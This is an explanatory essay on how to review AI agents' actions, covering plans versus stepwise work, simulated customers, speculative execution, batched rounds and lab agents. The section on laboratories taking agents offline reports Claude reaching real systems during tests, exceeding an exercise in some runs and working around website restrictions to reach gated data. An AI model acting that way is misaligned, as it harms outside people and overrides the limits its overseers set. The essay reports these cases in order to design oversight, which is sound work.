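Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, compared full plans with step-by-step work on about 3,000 questions. A typical question asks whether Google or the parent company of Instagram has more employees. The full plan has four steps: look up Google's figure, find Instagram's parent company, look up that company's figure and compare the two. Later steps refer to earlier results by number, so the agent can write all four before it has any data. If a step fails, the agent writes a new plan for the rest.

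Across four models, neither full plans nor working step by step was consistently more accurate, but full plans typically used a third to a half as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). On one set of questions, GPT-4.1-mini scored 80.4% with full plans and 80.6% step by step, but it read about 44,000 tokens per question with full plans and 119,000 step by step. The difference in accuracy was larger for some models. Qwen3 scored ten points higher step by step on questions about Wikipedia articles, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 15 points lower step by step on one database, where it often repeated a call that had already failed.

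This supports approval in advance less than it seems to. All the tasks only read data, so the agent could have run every lookup before review without affecting anyone. The plans also had no branches. They were robust because the agent replanned using the real results obtained so far, and a reviewer's approval of the original plan would not have covered the new one.

The trigger for replanning is also a poor fit for conversations. Otani and colleagues had the agent replan when a tool returned an error or nothing useful. A seller's answer of "£110, and that's final" is a valid result, so an agent following a linear plan would carry on to its next step. Otani and colleagues expect step-by-step work to remain better for exploratory or highly uncertain tasks.

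*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) reports an even larger advantage for planning first. On puzzles such as stacking blocks and routing parcels, the best model solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote the full plan in advance, and 40% when it acted step by step. The paper also proves that this gap comes from the agent's own shortcomings, because an agent that can act and observe could, given enough steps, always do at least as well by writing the full plan first and then following it.

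Every action in the puzzles has one known effect and no other party is involved, so the study can't show how well a full plan works when it depends on another party's replies. The models were also old ones, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. Still, when asked for a full plan to an unsolvable puzzle, they recognised that it was unsolvable in only 22 of 240 cases. If newer planners share even some of this weakness, a plan that looks complete gives reviewers little evidence that the task can be fully planned.

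### Replies that fit no branch

Every branching plan for a conversation with people needs a branch for replies the other branches don't cover. In that branch, the cautious choice is for the agent to stop and return to the reviewer, perhaps after sending a holding message the reviewer approved earlier. The plan then saves rounds of review only while replies fit the other branches. If each reply independently has a 10% chance of fitting none of them, the agent gets through six replies without stopping 53% of the time (0.9⁶). If the chance is 5%, it does so 74% of the time.

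Someone or something also has to decide which branch a reply belongs to. A shop's website may return a code for "out of stock", but a person may write "we could do £80 if you took sixty and collected them yourselves". A model that looks only for the price will treat this as "£80 or less" and accept, although the reviewer who approved that price never saw the conditions attached to it. Defining the branches narrowly, for example "£80 or less, same quantity, delivery included", and sending every other reply back to the reviewer is safer, but it interrupts the work more often.

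A few branches would help with the training day from the previous section. The agent needed three rounds: asking the venues for prices, making one of them a lower offer, and acting on the answer. The plan for the second round could include the third as a branch. If the venue accepts, or counters with a price below an agreed figure, the agent books it, orders lunch and sends the invitations. If anything else happens, it stops. That leaves two rounds and saves half a day of review. Approving all three rounds at once would also require a rule for choosing the most suitable venue before anyone has read the answers. "The cheapest one that is free on the day" would work if the company is willing to choose on price.

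## Simulating the reply, as in customer support

A branching plan covers only the replies its author thought of. The agent could instead rehearse the task with another language model playing the counterparty, and a reviewer could read the whole rehearsed conversation as one batch. Traders practise similarly with paper trading, in which orders never reach a market. Customer support is a good test of the idea because researchers have compared simulated customers with real people on the same tasks.

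A rehearsal produces a likely reply, but the agent needs the real one. If the agent can predict the reply reliably, it has little reason to ask. Otherwise, the rehearsal may follow an answer the customer never gives, and the reviewer then approves steps for a conversation that doesn't happen.

### What a real answer is worth

Suppose a customer complains that a jacket "isn't right" and wants the company to fix the problem. Past complaints suggest a 70% chance that the jacket is damaged and a 30% chance that it is the wrong size. The right remedy is a replacement if the jacket is damaged and an exchange if it is the wrong size. Choosing the right remedy earns 10 points, and choosing the wrong one earns nothing. Asking the customer which problem it is subtracts 1 point for the delay and annoyance.

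- If the agent doesn't ask, its best choice is to assume damage, which yields 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average.
- If it asks, it always picks the right remedy, which yields 10 − 1 = 9.
- If it rehearses with a simulator that always says "damage", it picks the same remedy as it would have guessed, which again yields 7.

The real answer is therefore worth 3 points before the cost of asking and 2 points after it.

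A more lifelike simulator does worse if the agent trusts its answer. Suppose the simulator returns "damage" in 70% of rehearsals and "wrong size" in 30%, matching the rates among real customers. Its answer is unrelated to this customer's jacket, so it is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), which yields 5.8. Repeating the rehearsal a hundred times would show that damage is more likely, but the agent already knew that, so the result would only return to 7.

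How much the agent gains by asking depends on how predictable the answer is.

| Chance of the likelier cause | Points without asking | Points after asking | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| 70% | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| 90% | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 95% | 9.5 | 9 | −0.5 |

Above 90%, the agent should act without asking, and the task no longer depends on the reply. Below 90%, a simulator can't replace the question unless it contains information about this case that the agent lacks. For example, its developers might have built it from returns data showing that this jacket runs small. That would improve the agent's odds, but so would giving the agent the data.

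Simulation is more useful for finding answers the agent hadn't considered. If the rehearsals turn up both "damage" and "wrong size", the agent can write a branch for each. The reviewer approves both branches, the agent asks the real customer, and the result is 9. The simulator has helped write a branching plan, but the customer still supplies the reply.

### Simulated customers compared with real people

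Much of the evidence comes from τ-bench, a benchmark with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. A language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to return an order or change a flight. The agent has to follow the company's policy and make the right changes in a test database. A program then checks the final state of the database.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play the customers in all 165 tasks. They then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators and the same agent, GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. Most of the general-purpose models were easier customers than the people were, and the agent's success rate reached 77.8% with the easiest one. A company that rehearsed with that simulator would expect 22% of its conversations to fail, but 36% of the conversations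 with people failed.

The simulators also wrote differently. These are the figures for GPT-4o, a model that researchers often use to play customers:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The difference that most damages a rehearsal is how much customers reveal at the start. Simulators often give a full name, email address, order number and date in one message. A real customer is more likely to ask only for help with a return, so the agent has to ask for the rest. Each question adds a step that depends on the customer's reply and was missing from the rehearsal, so the approved batch may lack messages that the real conversation needs.

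Zhou and colleagues score simulators out of 100 by averaging four measures of how customers behave, one of how closely the agent's success rates match, and one of how closely the customers' ratings match. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. A prompt based on the study's findings made GPT-5-mini more lifelike in some respects but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6 on 50 tasks.

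Even a simulator with a perfect score would not be a substitute for asking the customer, because the behavioural measures compare averages. A simulator that was polite in 15.3% of its messages would match people exactly on politeness, but it might not predict what any one customer will write. The lifelike simulator in the jacket example likewise has the right proportions but no information about the jacket.

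The benchmark's automatic check is also a poor guide to whether a conversation went well. People judged 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful, and 33% of those it marked as passes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. A reviewer who sees that a rehearsal passed therefore knows fairly little about how a real customer would have found it.

In an earlier study, *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate on the retail tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

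The researchers then chose 18 retail tasks for a comparison with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. To measure difficulty, they ran each task five times with a simulated customer. They picked three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five, so the average success rate with simulated customers was 50% by design. With the American participants it was 45.2%, but the differences at individual difficulty levels were much larger. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with the simulator, it succeeded with 30.8% of the Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator, it succeeded with 39.0% of the Americans.

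Chance probably explains part of this. An agent can fail a task five times through bad luck, and Seshadri and colleagues used the same five runs to select the tasks and to compare them with people. Chance is less likely to explain the differences between groups of participants, because they all worked from the same pool of tasks. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. Simulation was also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with an average gap between simulated and real success rates of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English.

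The people in both studies were playing a part, and someone who has really received a damaged jacket may behave differently from them. Newer models may also simulate customers better than the models in the studies did. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons between agents, then running a smaller set of tasks with people. That is sensible for testing an agent before release, but it doesn't help a reviewer with one customer's case, because only that customer can provide the check.

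### Working ahead on a predicted result

A system can also use a predicted reply to save time, without treating it as true. Processors have long done this through speculative execution, starting work before it is certain to be needed and discarding it if the guess was wrong. *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to coding agents, which can spend minutes waiting for a test to finish.

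1. A small model guesses the agent's next action, and the runtime starts it in a private copy of the workspace.
2. A second model predicts what that action will return. The small model uses the prediction to guess the action after that, and so on.
3. When the main agent chooses its real next action, the runtime checks that it is the one already under way. It also checks that the files the action read are still current, that the recorded output is sound and that any changes the action made still apply.
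4. If every check passes, the agent receives the real output from the private copy. Otherwise the runtime discards the work and runs the agent's chosen action in the normal way.

This made agents 1.31 times as fast on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, which cut the time taken by about 24%. Agents were 1.35 times as fast on 28 command-line tasks and 1.27 times as fast on 18 much longer coding projects. An audit of 4,010 checks found no result that the runtime had wrongly accepted.

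The predicted outputs matched the real ones 65% of the time. A wrong prediction wastes only computing time, because the runtime commits an action only on its real output. But a reviewer who approves a rehearsed conversation has no real output to compare with the prediction. If each of six predicted replies had a 65% chance of being right, the whole conversation would be right about 8% of the time (0.65⁶). A customer's reply is easier to predict in one respect, since the prediction only has to lead to the same next step, not match word for word. But long chains of guesses failed in the coding tests too. The runtime could guess up to six actions ahead, and no chain had more than four accepted.

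Yu and colleagues' runtime can get a real result before commit because it can run a test in a copy of the workspace. A customer can't be copied, so the runtime doesn't send messages over the network or take irreversible actions ahead of time. It holds those actions until the main agent has reached them in the normal order, with the real results of all its earlier steps.

Working ahead could still shorten reviews in customer support. While the customer is typing, the agent could draft a response to each likely answer for a support worker to review. If the customer then says the jacket is damaged, the agent can send the approved response immediately. As with any branching plan, the worker would have to read some drafts that the agent never sends.

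### When the message itself does the harm

A company might let an agent talk freely to customers and stage only its changes to records, such as refunds and cancellations. This assumes that conversation is harmless. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows how that assumption can fail.

On the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that travellers could apply for the reduced fare after their trip, within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue. According to another page of the website, the policy did not cover requests made after the trip. Moffatt relied on the chatbot's answer and booked a flight that day and a return flight five days later. Air Canada refused to refund the difference in price.

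The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot had told a customer, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

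The chatbot's answer caused the loss because the customer acted on it. The chatbot had not booked a flight or issued a refund, so holding back changes to the airline's records would not have prevented the loss. The airline never explained what kind of chatbot it used, so the case isn't evidence about how often modern agents make such errors. It does show that a message to a customer can be an external effect that causes a loss, even if the agent takes no other action.

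Some messages carry more of this risk than others. An agent does little harm by asking a badly judged question about whether a jacket is damaged or the wrong size, but if it states the terms of a refund, the customer may spend money relying on them.

Rehearsal can help here, because the error in the chatbot's answer did not depend on what the customer said next. Someone who knew the policy could have caught the error by asking the same question in advance. However, that review would have covered only the rehearsed answer. An agent that writes each answer afresh may word the policy differently for the next customer, so the company would have to reuse the approved wording or check each new answer before sending it.

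### Approving every message

The more thorough remedy is for a support worker to review each message before it goes out. The AI system drafts a response, and the worker sends it, edits it or writes another. The customer's real answer arrives before the next draft, so nobody has to predict it.

Companies already use AI this way, mainly to make support staff more productive. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support workers as their company gradually introduced a tool that suggested responses during live chats. Workers could ignore the suggestions. With the tool, they resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers improved in both speed and quality, while the most experienced and skilled workers became slightly faster but did slightly lower-quality work.

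The study measured productivity, so it doesn't show how many bad drafts the workers caught. The small fall in quality among the best workers is still a reason for caution, since a company would want them as reviewers. The tool used a much older language model than today's agents do, and better drafts would probably need less correction. They might also get less attention, as happened when users of file-handling agents switched on automatic approval to escape the prompts.

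The main drawback of this approach is that every conversation needs a person. At 15% higher productivity, about 87 workers can do what 100 did before (100 ÷ 1.15), so most of the labour remains. A worker may be able to follow a few chats at once, but has to know each one well enough to judge the next draft. If a conversation needs eight drafts and each takes 30 seconds to read, the worker spends four minutes reading, split into eight parts whose timing depends on when the customer answers. Deferred commit normally avoids these interruptions by letting the worker review a finished batch, but it can't do so when the replies have to be real.

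### Why AI laboratories have taken agents offline

A rehearsal is safe only if nothing in it reaches the outside world. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude, Anthropic's model, gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Telling an agent that its actions are simulated does not stop them from reaching real systems, so the software around the agent has to block the connection.

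Other tests have deliberately connected models to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network and gave it internet access, as the institute normally did then. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer gives models live internet access by default in these tests.

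Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports milder problems, in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have and worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token. The company describes the real-world impact as minimal, but it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations in October 2026, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

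OpenAI's reasons had more to do with hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, cites a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence that the company's forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability in OpenAI's own safety framework. OpenAI began to isolate its riskier work from the internet, at what it calls great cost and delay to its research. By November, frontier training ran in an environment with no internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

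These measures prevent external effects by giving up real replies. An offline copy of a shop's website can show saved pages, but not how the shop would respond to an order nobody has placed. Developers have to program that response or have a model invent it. If that response is wrong, the agent may learn a rule that the real shop doesn't follow. Customer support also requires simulated customers, and Zhou and colleagues warn that training on unrealistic ones could push agents in the wrong direction.

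Offline tests may also miss the kind of behaviour that led Anthropic to withdraw live access. Claude worked around restrictions on real websites, and a simulated site would reveal this tendency only if its developers had included similar restrictions and ways around them.

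## Working in reviewed rounds, as laboratories do

An agent that needs real replies has to take real actions, but it can take them in reviewed batches instead of one by one. Scientists often work in batches for reasons unrelated to AI. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2016) point out in *Batched Bandit Problems* that every clinical trial treats patients in groups, because it is impractical to wait for each patient's outcome before treating the next.

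A plan needs at least as many rounds as there are steps in its longest chain where each step depends on the reply to the one before. But an agent can often switch to a plan that needs fewer rounds, though more actions.

### Finding one dose among 1,000

Suppose a laboratory wants to find which of 1,000 doses of a drug is the weakest that still kills a bacterium. It knows that the strongest dose works, and that every dose stronger than a working one also works. Each test uses a fresh dish and takes a day.

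If the laboratory tests one dose at a time, it should test the middle one of the remaining doses each time. Each result rules out about half of them, so ten tests are enough (2¹⁰ = 1,024). If the laboratory has only one round, it has to test all 999 weaker doses at once.

With two rounds, it can start with 31 doses spaced 32 apart, from dose 32 to dose 992. The results leave at most 32 candidates, and another 31 tests find the right one. In general, *k* tests split the candidates into *k* + 1 groups and show which group contains the answer. So *r* rounds of *k* tests suffice when

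*(k + 1)ʳ ≥ 1,000*

| Rounds | Tests in each round | Tests in total | Days, if each review takes half a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 999 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 31 | 62 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 27 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 15 |

The second round saves 937 tests. Going from three rounds to ten saves only 17 more and adds ten and a half days.

The reviewer may not need to see every batch here. The rule "spread the tests evenly over the doses still in question" determines each batch from the earlier results, so a reviewer who approves the rule has approved a plan that branches according to those results. Reviewing each batch separately is useful if the results might not fit the rule, for example if a dose fails even though a weaker one worked.

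### The adaptivity gap

In the dose search, the laboratory always finds the answer, and the number of rounds affects only how many tests it needs. If the number of tests is fixed, fewer rounds can make the result worse. The adaptivity gap measures this loss as the ratio between the best result when each choice can use earlier responses and the best result when all choices are fixed in advance.

Patton, Russo and Singla (2023), in *Submodular Norms with Applications To Online Facility Location and Stochastic Probing*, give a formal definition. There are *n* items with uncertain results *X* = (*X*₁, …, *Xₙ*), which are independent of each other and have known probabilities. *F* is the collection of sets of items that the agent may test, for example those within its budget. The function *f* gives the value of a set of results. Then

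*adaptivity gap = Adap(X, F, f) ÷ NA(X, F, f)*

*Adap* is the highest expected value the agent can achieve if it sees each result before choosing the next item. *NA* is the highest expected value it can achieve if it chooses a whole set from *F* at the start. The ratio of *Adap* to *NA* can't be below 1, because an adaptive agent can ignore the results.

For example, a laboratory with £3,000 wants antibodies against two viruses. A £1,000 procedure yields an antibody against one of them, with equal chances for each. There is also a £2,000 kit for each virus, which always yields the antibody against it. The laboratory can afford the procedure and one kit. If it orders both at once, it gets 1.5 different antibodies on average, because half the time the kit duplicates the procedure's result. If it waits for the result before choosing a kit, it always gets both. The adaptivity gap is 2 ÷ 1.5,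 or about 1.33.

The gap is small here because returns diminish. For example, a second antibody against the same virus adds nothing. Mathematicians call functions with diminishing returns submodular. Bradac, Singla and Zuzic proved in *(Near) Optimal Adaptivity Gaps for Stochastic Multi-Value Probing* (2019) that the worst possible gap is exactly 2 for submodular objectives that never fall when the agent tests more items. Their result allows any restriction on the order of tests, as long as the agent may always stop early. Patton and colleagues extended the upper limit of 2 to submodular norms, which measure the overall size of a list of numerical results, for example by the sum, the maximum or the total of the five largest results.

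The proof uses a rehearsal. The agent runs its adaptive strategy on made-up results, drawn with the right probabilities, and records which items it tests. It then tests exactly those items for real. The real results differ from the rehearsed ones, but for any single item, having both results would be worth at most twice as much on average as having one. Because returns diminish, the same comparison holds for each remaining item in turn, so a rehearsed batch achieves at least half of what a fully adaptive agent could.

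Rehearsal did much worse for the damaged jacket in the previous section because the right remedy depended on the customer's answer. Such tasks don't have diminishing returns, since the answer and the matching remedy are worth more together than separately. Bradac and colleagues note that the gap can be arbitrarily large for general objectives or constraints. Suppose a patient has one of 50 equally likely strains of an infection and time for only one treatment, and each treatment cures one strain. A doctor who waits for a test to identify the strain always cures the patient, while one who orders the treatment at the same time as the test has a 1 in 50 chance. The gap is a factor of 50, and with 500 strains it would be a factor of 500.

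Rubinstein and Singla (2026) studied a case between these extremes in *Secretary, Prophet, and Stochastic Probing via Big-Decisions-First*. The objective is the total value of the items the agent keeps. Almost any rules may restrict which items it can test and which of those it can keep, as long as any part of an allowed selection is also allowed. In April 2026 they published examples in which the gap grows at least as fast as (log *n*)², apart from much smaller factors. That figure is four times as large for a million items as for a thousand.

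An adaptive agent does well in these examples by testing the most valuable items first and choosing among the lesser ones based on the results. This suggests asking the highest-stakes questions in the first round. However, Rubinstein and Singla built their examples to be as hard as possible, and the gaps may be much smaller in ordinary tasks.

### How much a few rounds recover

In *Stochastic Submodular Cover with Limited Adaptivity*, Agarwal, Assadi and Khanna (2018) worked out how much an agent gains from each additional round when it must reach a target at the lowest expected cost. An example is installing sensors until they cover a building, when any sensor may cover less than expected. Because lower costs are better, the gap here is the cost of the limited plan divided by the cost of the fully adaptive one.

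If the target is *Q* units of coverage, their algorithm with *r* rounds costs at most about *Q*^(1/*r*) times as much as the best fully adaptive one. The exact bound also includes logarithmic factors that depend on *Q*, the number of items and their highest price. For *Q* = 1,000, the main factor is 1,000 with one round, 32 with two, 10 with three and 2 with ten. The dose search follows the same pattern, dividing the candidates into 1,000, 32, 10 or 2 groups per round.

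No algorithm can do much better in every case. Agarwal and colleagues constructed examples in which every *r*-round algorithm, even with unlimited computing power, costs at least about *Q*^(1/*r*) ÷ *r*³ times the adaptive optimum. In those examples, one more round would be enough to match the optimum, because the best adaptive algorithm needs only *r* + 1 rounds.

In each round, Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm fixes an order, then tries items one by one and stops when coverage reaches a set level. A reviewer would therefore approve an ordered list with a stopping rule, which differs slightly from a batch that goes out all at once. If all the items in a round must go out together and the agent must be certain of reaching the target, the last round has to include every remaining item, because any smaller selection might fall short. Agarwal and colleagues show that their results carry over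 to such batches if the agent may accept a small chance of missing the target.

Fewer rounds may be enough in practice than these worst cases suggest. Ghuge, Gupta and Nagarajan (2021), in *The Power of Adaptivity for Stochastic Submodular Cover*, tightened the bound so that it no longer depends on the number of items or their costs. They also tested their algorithm on problems of about 1,200 items built from real datasets. Total costs fell sharply over the first few rounds, and six or seven rounds did nearly as well as full adaptivity. About six rounds were enough in a second set of tests modelled on medical diagnosis, where one result can change the probabilities of others.

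### When every test affects someone

In a clinical trial, each test is also a treatment, so patients bear the cost of exploring. Statisticians study this trade-off as a bandit problem, named after slot machines with unknown odds. There are *T* patients and several treatments, and the policy chooses a treatment for each patient. Its regret is the benefit it misses by not giving everyone the best treatment:

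*regret = T × (average benefit of the best treatment) − (average benefits of the treatments given, added up over all patients)*

If one treatment cures 60% of patients and another 50%, every ten patients who get the worse one add an average of one missed cure to the regret. Nobody knows the cure rates in advance, so the usual standard is worst-case regret, the largest expected regret over all the cure rates the treatments might have.

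When a policy can use each patient's outcome before treating the next, the best achievable worst-case regret grows with the square root of *T*. Perchet and colleagues showed how close a policy can come to this rate with two treatments and only a few batches. Gao, Han and colleagues extended the result to any number of treatments in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019). With *M* batches, the regret grows as *T* to the power 1 ÷ (2 − 2^(1−*M*)).

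| Batches | Worst-case regret grows as | For a million patients, before constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *T* | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | *T*^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| 3 | *T*^(4/7) | 2,683 |
| 4 | *T*^(8/15) | 1,585 |
| One per patient | *T*^(1/2) | 1,000 |

In each batch except the last, the policy gives all the remaining treatments equally often, then drops those that are clearly worse. Everyone in the last batch gets the treatment with the best average so far. The batches grow quickly. With three batches and a million patients, the formula puts roughly 2,700 patients in the first, 136,000 in the second and 861,000 in the last. The small first batch also suits review, since a mistake in it would affect fewer than 0.3% of the patients.

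Gao and colleagues proved that about log log *T* batches are necessary and sufficient to come close to the fully adaptive result. This number grows so slowly that, with base-2 logarithms, squaring the number of patients from a million to a trillion adds only one batch.

However, "about" allows for a constant multiple, and "close" ignores logarithmic factors in the regret. With ten treatments and a million patients, those factors alone multiply the upper bound by about nine, and the theorem leaves a further constant unspecified. The result shows how regret changes with the number of batches, but it doesn't predict the outcome of a particular trial. Also, so few batches are enough only for worst-case regret. If one treatment is clearly better, a fully adaptive policy can find it with much less regret, and matching that policy takes close to log *T* batches.

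### What the theorems assume

The first assumption is that testing something doesn't change it. The dose search uses a fresh dish for each test. If a doctor gave 31 doses to one patient, each dose after the first would act on someone who had already received the drug. People can also react to being tested, as a seller might after several low offers from the same buyer.

The theorems also apply only if conditions stay the same between rounds. In the bandit results, each treatment's cure rate is constant from the first patient to the last. If the bacterium in the dose search becomes more resistant while a reviewer is reading the first results, the threshold may lie outside the range tested in the second batch. Longer reviews make such changes more likely.

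Finally, the agent has to be able to afford many tests at once. If each dose test costs £1,000, finishing in two rounds instead of ten raises the total cost from £10,000 to £62,000. The time saved may justify that, but an agent that needs a roof repaired can't hire 31 contractors for the same job and then choose the best repair.

Most of the results also assume that one item's outcome reveals nothing about another's. Ghuge and colleagues removed that assumption for the coverage problem. With *r* rounds, the penalty is then about *s*^(1/*r*), where *s* is the number of possible scenarios, and no longer depends on the target.

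### Six rounds of protein recipes

Automated laboratories often meet these conditions. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's model GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. They wanted to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell contents instead of in living cells. GPT-5 designed a batch of recipes, robots mixed them and measured how much protein each one made, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch.

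| Round | Plates | Different recipes | How the team chose among the valid designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | Critique by another language model |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | Critique by another language model |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Critique by another language model |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | At random |
| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | At random |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | Grades for GPT-5's reasoning, using criteria written by experts |

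The six rounds took six months. The cheapest recipe made a standard test protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous published record of $698, and produced 27% more protein per litre.

Before each round, software checked that the robots could carry out every design and that each one used permitted volumes, available ingredients and the required controls. GPT-5 wrote twice as many designs as the team needed because some failed this check. A person would have taken far longer, needing 125 hours to read the first round's recipes at one minute each.

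People had more influence on the conditions for each round. They adjusted stock solutions when GPT-5 noted that repeated measurements varied too much, bought ingredients it suggested, and improved the DNA and the cell extract. Before the fourth round, they gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis software and the paper describing the previous record. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that people still had to oversee protocol improvements and the handling of ingredients.

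These changes make it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from feedback between rounds. The largest gain came in the fourth round, when GPT-5 had better ingredients and tools as well as more data.

The team found fundamental design flaws in two of the 480 plates, but only after the robots had run them. In one, GPT-5 had overridden a required volume to make room for other ingredients, so the wells held too much liquid. In the other, a unit conversion error left every well with only two sugars, which can't produce protein. A biologist would probably have noticed the second mistake at a glance, but the software checked only whether the robots could mix a recipe. The harm was small because a failed plate wastes materials and a place in the queue but affects nobody outside the laboratory.

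### Rounds that corrected a wrong turn

Cutts, Coller and colleagues (2026), in *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery*, give clearer evidence of what an agent can learn between rounds. At Google, they had AI agents design aptamers, short strands of DNA that bind to a particular protein. Each of three rounds tested about 1,000 designs and took about ten days. Testing 3,000 designs one at a time, at ten days each, would take about 82 years.

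| Share of new designs that bound to the target | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrombin, a protein known to bind DNA | 0.0% | 26.0% | 42.1% |
| Myoglobin, a protein with no natural site for DNA | 10.2% | 3.7% | 33.5% |

The fall for myoglobin in the second round was the most informative result. The agents had concentrated on a folded shape called a G-quadruplex, which seemed to bind well. The second round also tested the designs against other proteins, and many also bound to those. An agent analysing the data found that 97% of these unselective designs were G-quadruplexes. For the third round, the agents moved most of the myoglobin designs to other shapes, which accounted for almost all of the successes.

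Simulation could not have replaced the experiments. Cutts and colleagues checked 12 computational measures against the third-round results for myoglobin, and most picked out the successful designs no better than chance. The two that did better estimate only how cleanly a strand folds and do not account for the protein it is supposed to bind.

The researchers kept control of the laboratory procedure. The agents recommended changes, such as adding potassium chloride to the binding solution, but the researchers used the same solution in all three rounds, which also made the rounds easier to compare.

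### One measurement at a time

Some laboratory agents choose each measurement after seeing the last. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, let an agent use an instrument that separates and identifies chemicals. Chemists had prepared a plate with 28 versions of a reaction that makes a dye, and the agent looked for the version that yielded the most product. A researcher approved the method, the samples and the maximum number of measurements at the start, so the agent didn't need approval for each measurement. At one point it worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from a researcher, submitting 13 samples and analysing 16 results.

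The researcher asked for every sample to be measured, so this run doesn't show how well the agent chooses what to measure. Liu and colleagues replayed the stored data, revealing each result only when the agent asked for it. The agent typically reached the best sample at about its seventh measurement, while a random order would take 14.5 on average. With a limit of eight or more measurements, it identified the best sample every time.

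This comparison used a random order, but measuring the adaptivity gap would require the best fixed order. Someone who knows chemistry might list the promising samples first and do nearly as well without seeing any results. At 15 minutes per measurement, the whole plate takes seven hours, and finding the best sample sooner saves only a little under two. A single approved batch of all 28 samples would have worked here, although it wouldn't for a plate of thousands.

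In other cases the loop is too fast for a person to approve each step. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026) describes a system that mixes dyes to match a target colour. It completed six runs of 48 mixtures each in a little over 24 hours and chose every mixture without human intervention. A reviewer approving each mixture would have received a request about every five minutes. The researchers plan to have the system propose several mixtures at a time, which would also make review in rounds easier.

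### Events that end before a reviewer can look

Rounds can't help when the agent has to act while something is happening. A biologist who wants detailed images of a cell dividing may wait hours for a division that ends soon after it starts. According to the review *Smart microscopy*, event-driven microscopes solve this by imaging at low detail and switching to high detail when software detects the event.

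*Event-triggered STED imaging* describes a microscope that makes this switch within tens of milliseconds. It monitors a square of the sample 80 micrometres across and analyses the images as they arrive. When it detects an event, such as a sudden spike in brightness, it pauses monitoring to take detailed images of a small area around it. Alvelid, Koerfer and Eggeling (2026), in *Smart event-triggered MINFLUX microscopy to catch and follow rare events*, apply the same idea to MINFLUX, which measures one molecule at a time. This often takes minutes or hours, so users have to choose carefully where and when to do it.

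When a decision must be made within tens of milliseconds, a person can't review it but can approve the rule for it in advance. With the STED microscope, the user fixes the settings for the detailed images before the experiment starts. The software saves the images leading up to each event so the user can check later whether the event was real. This is a branching plan with one branch that repeats, and like other plans of this kind, it can't respond to interesting events that its rule doesn't cover. The microscope keeps monitoring them at low detail, and they are over by the time a person sees the recording.

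## Holding back only the last step of a web transaction

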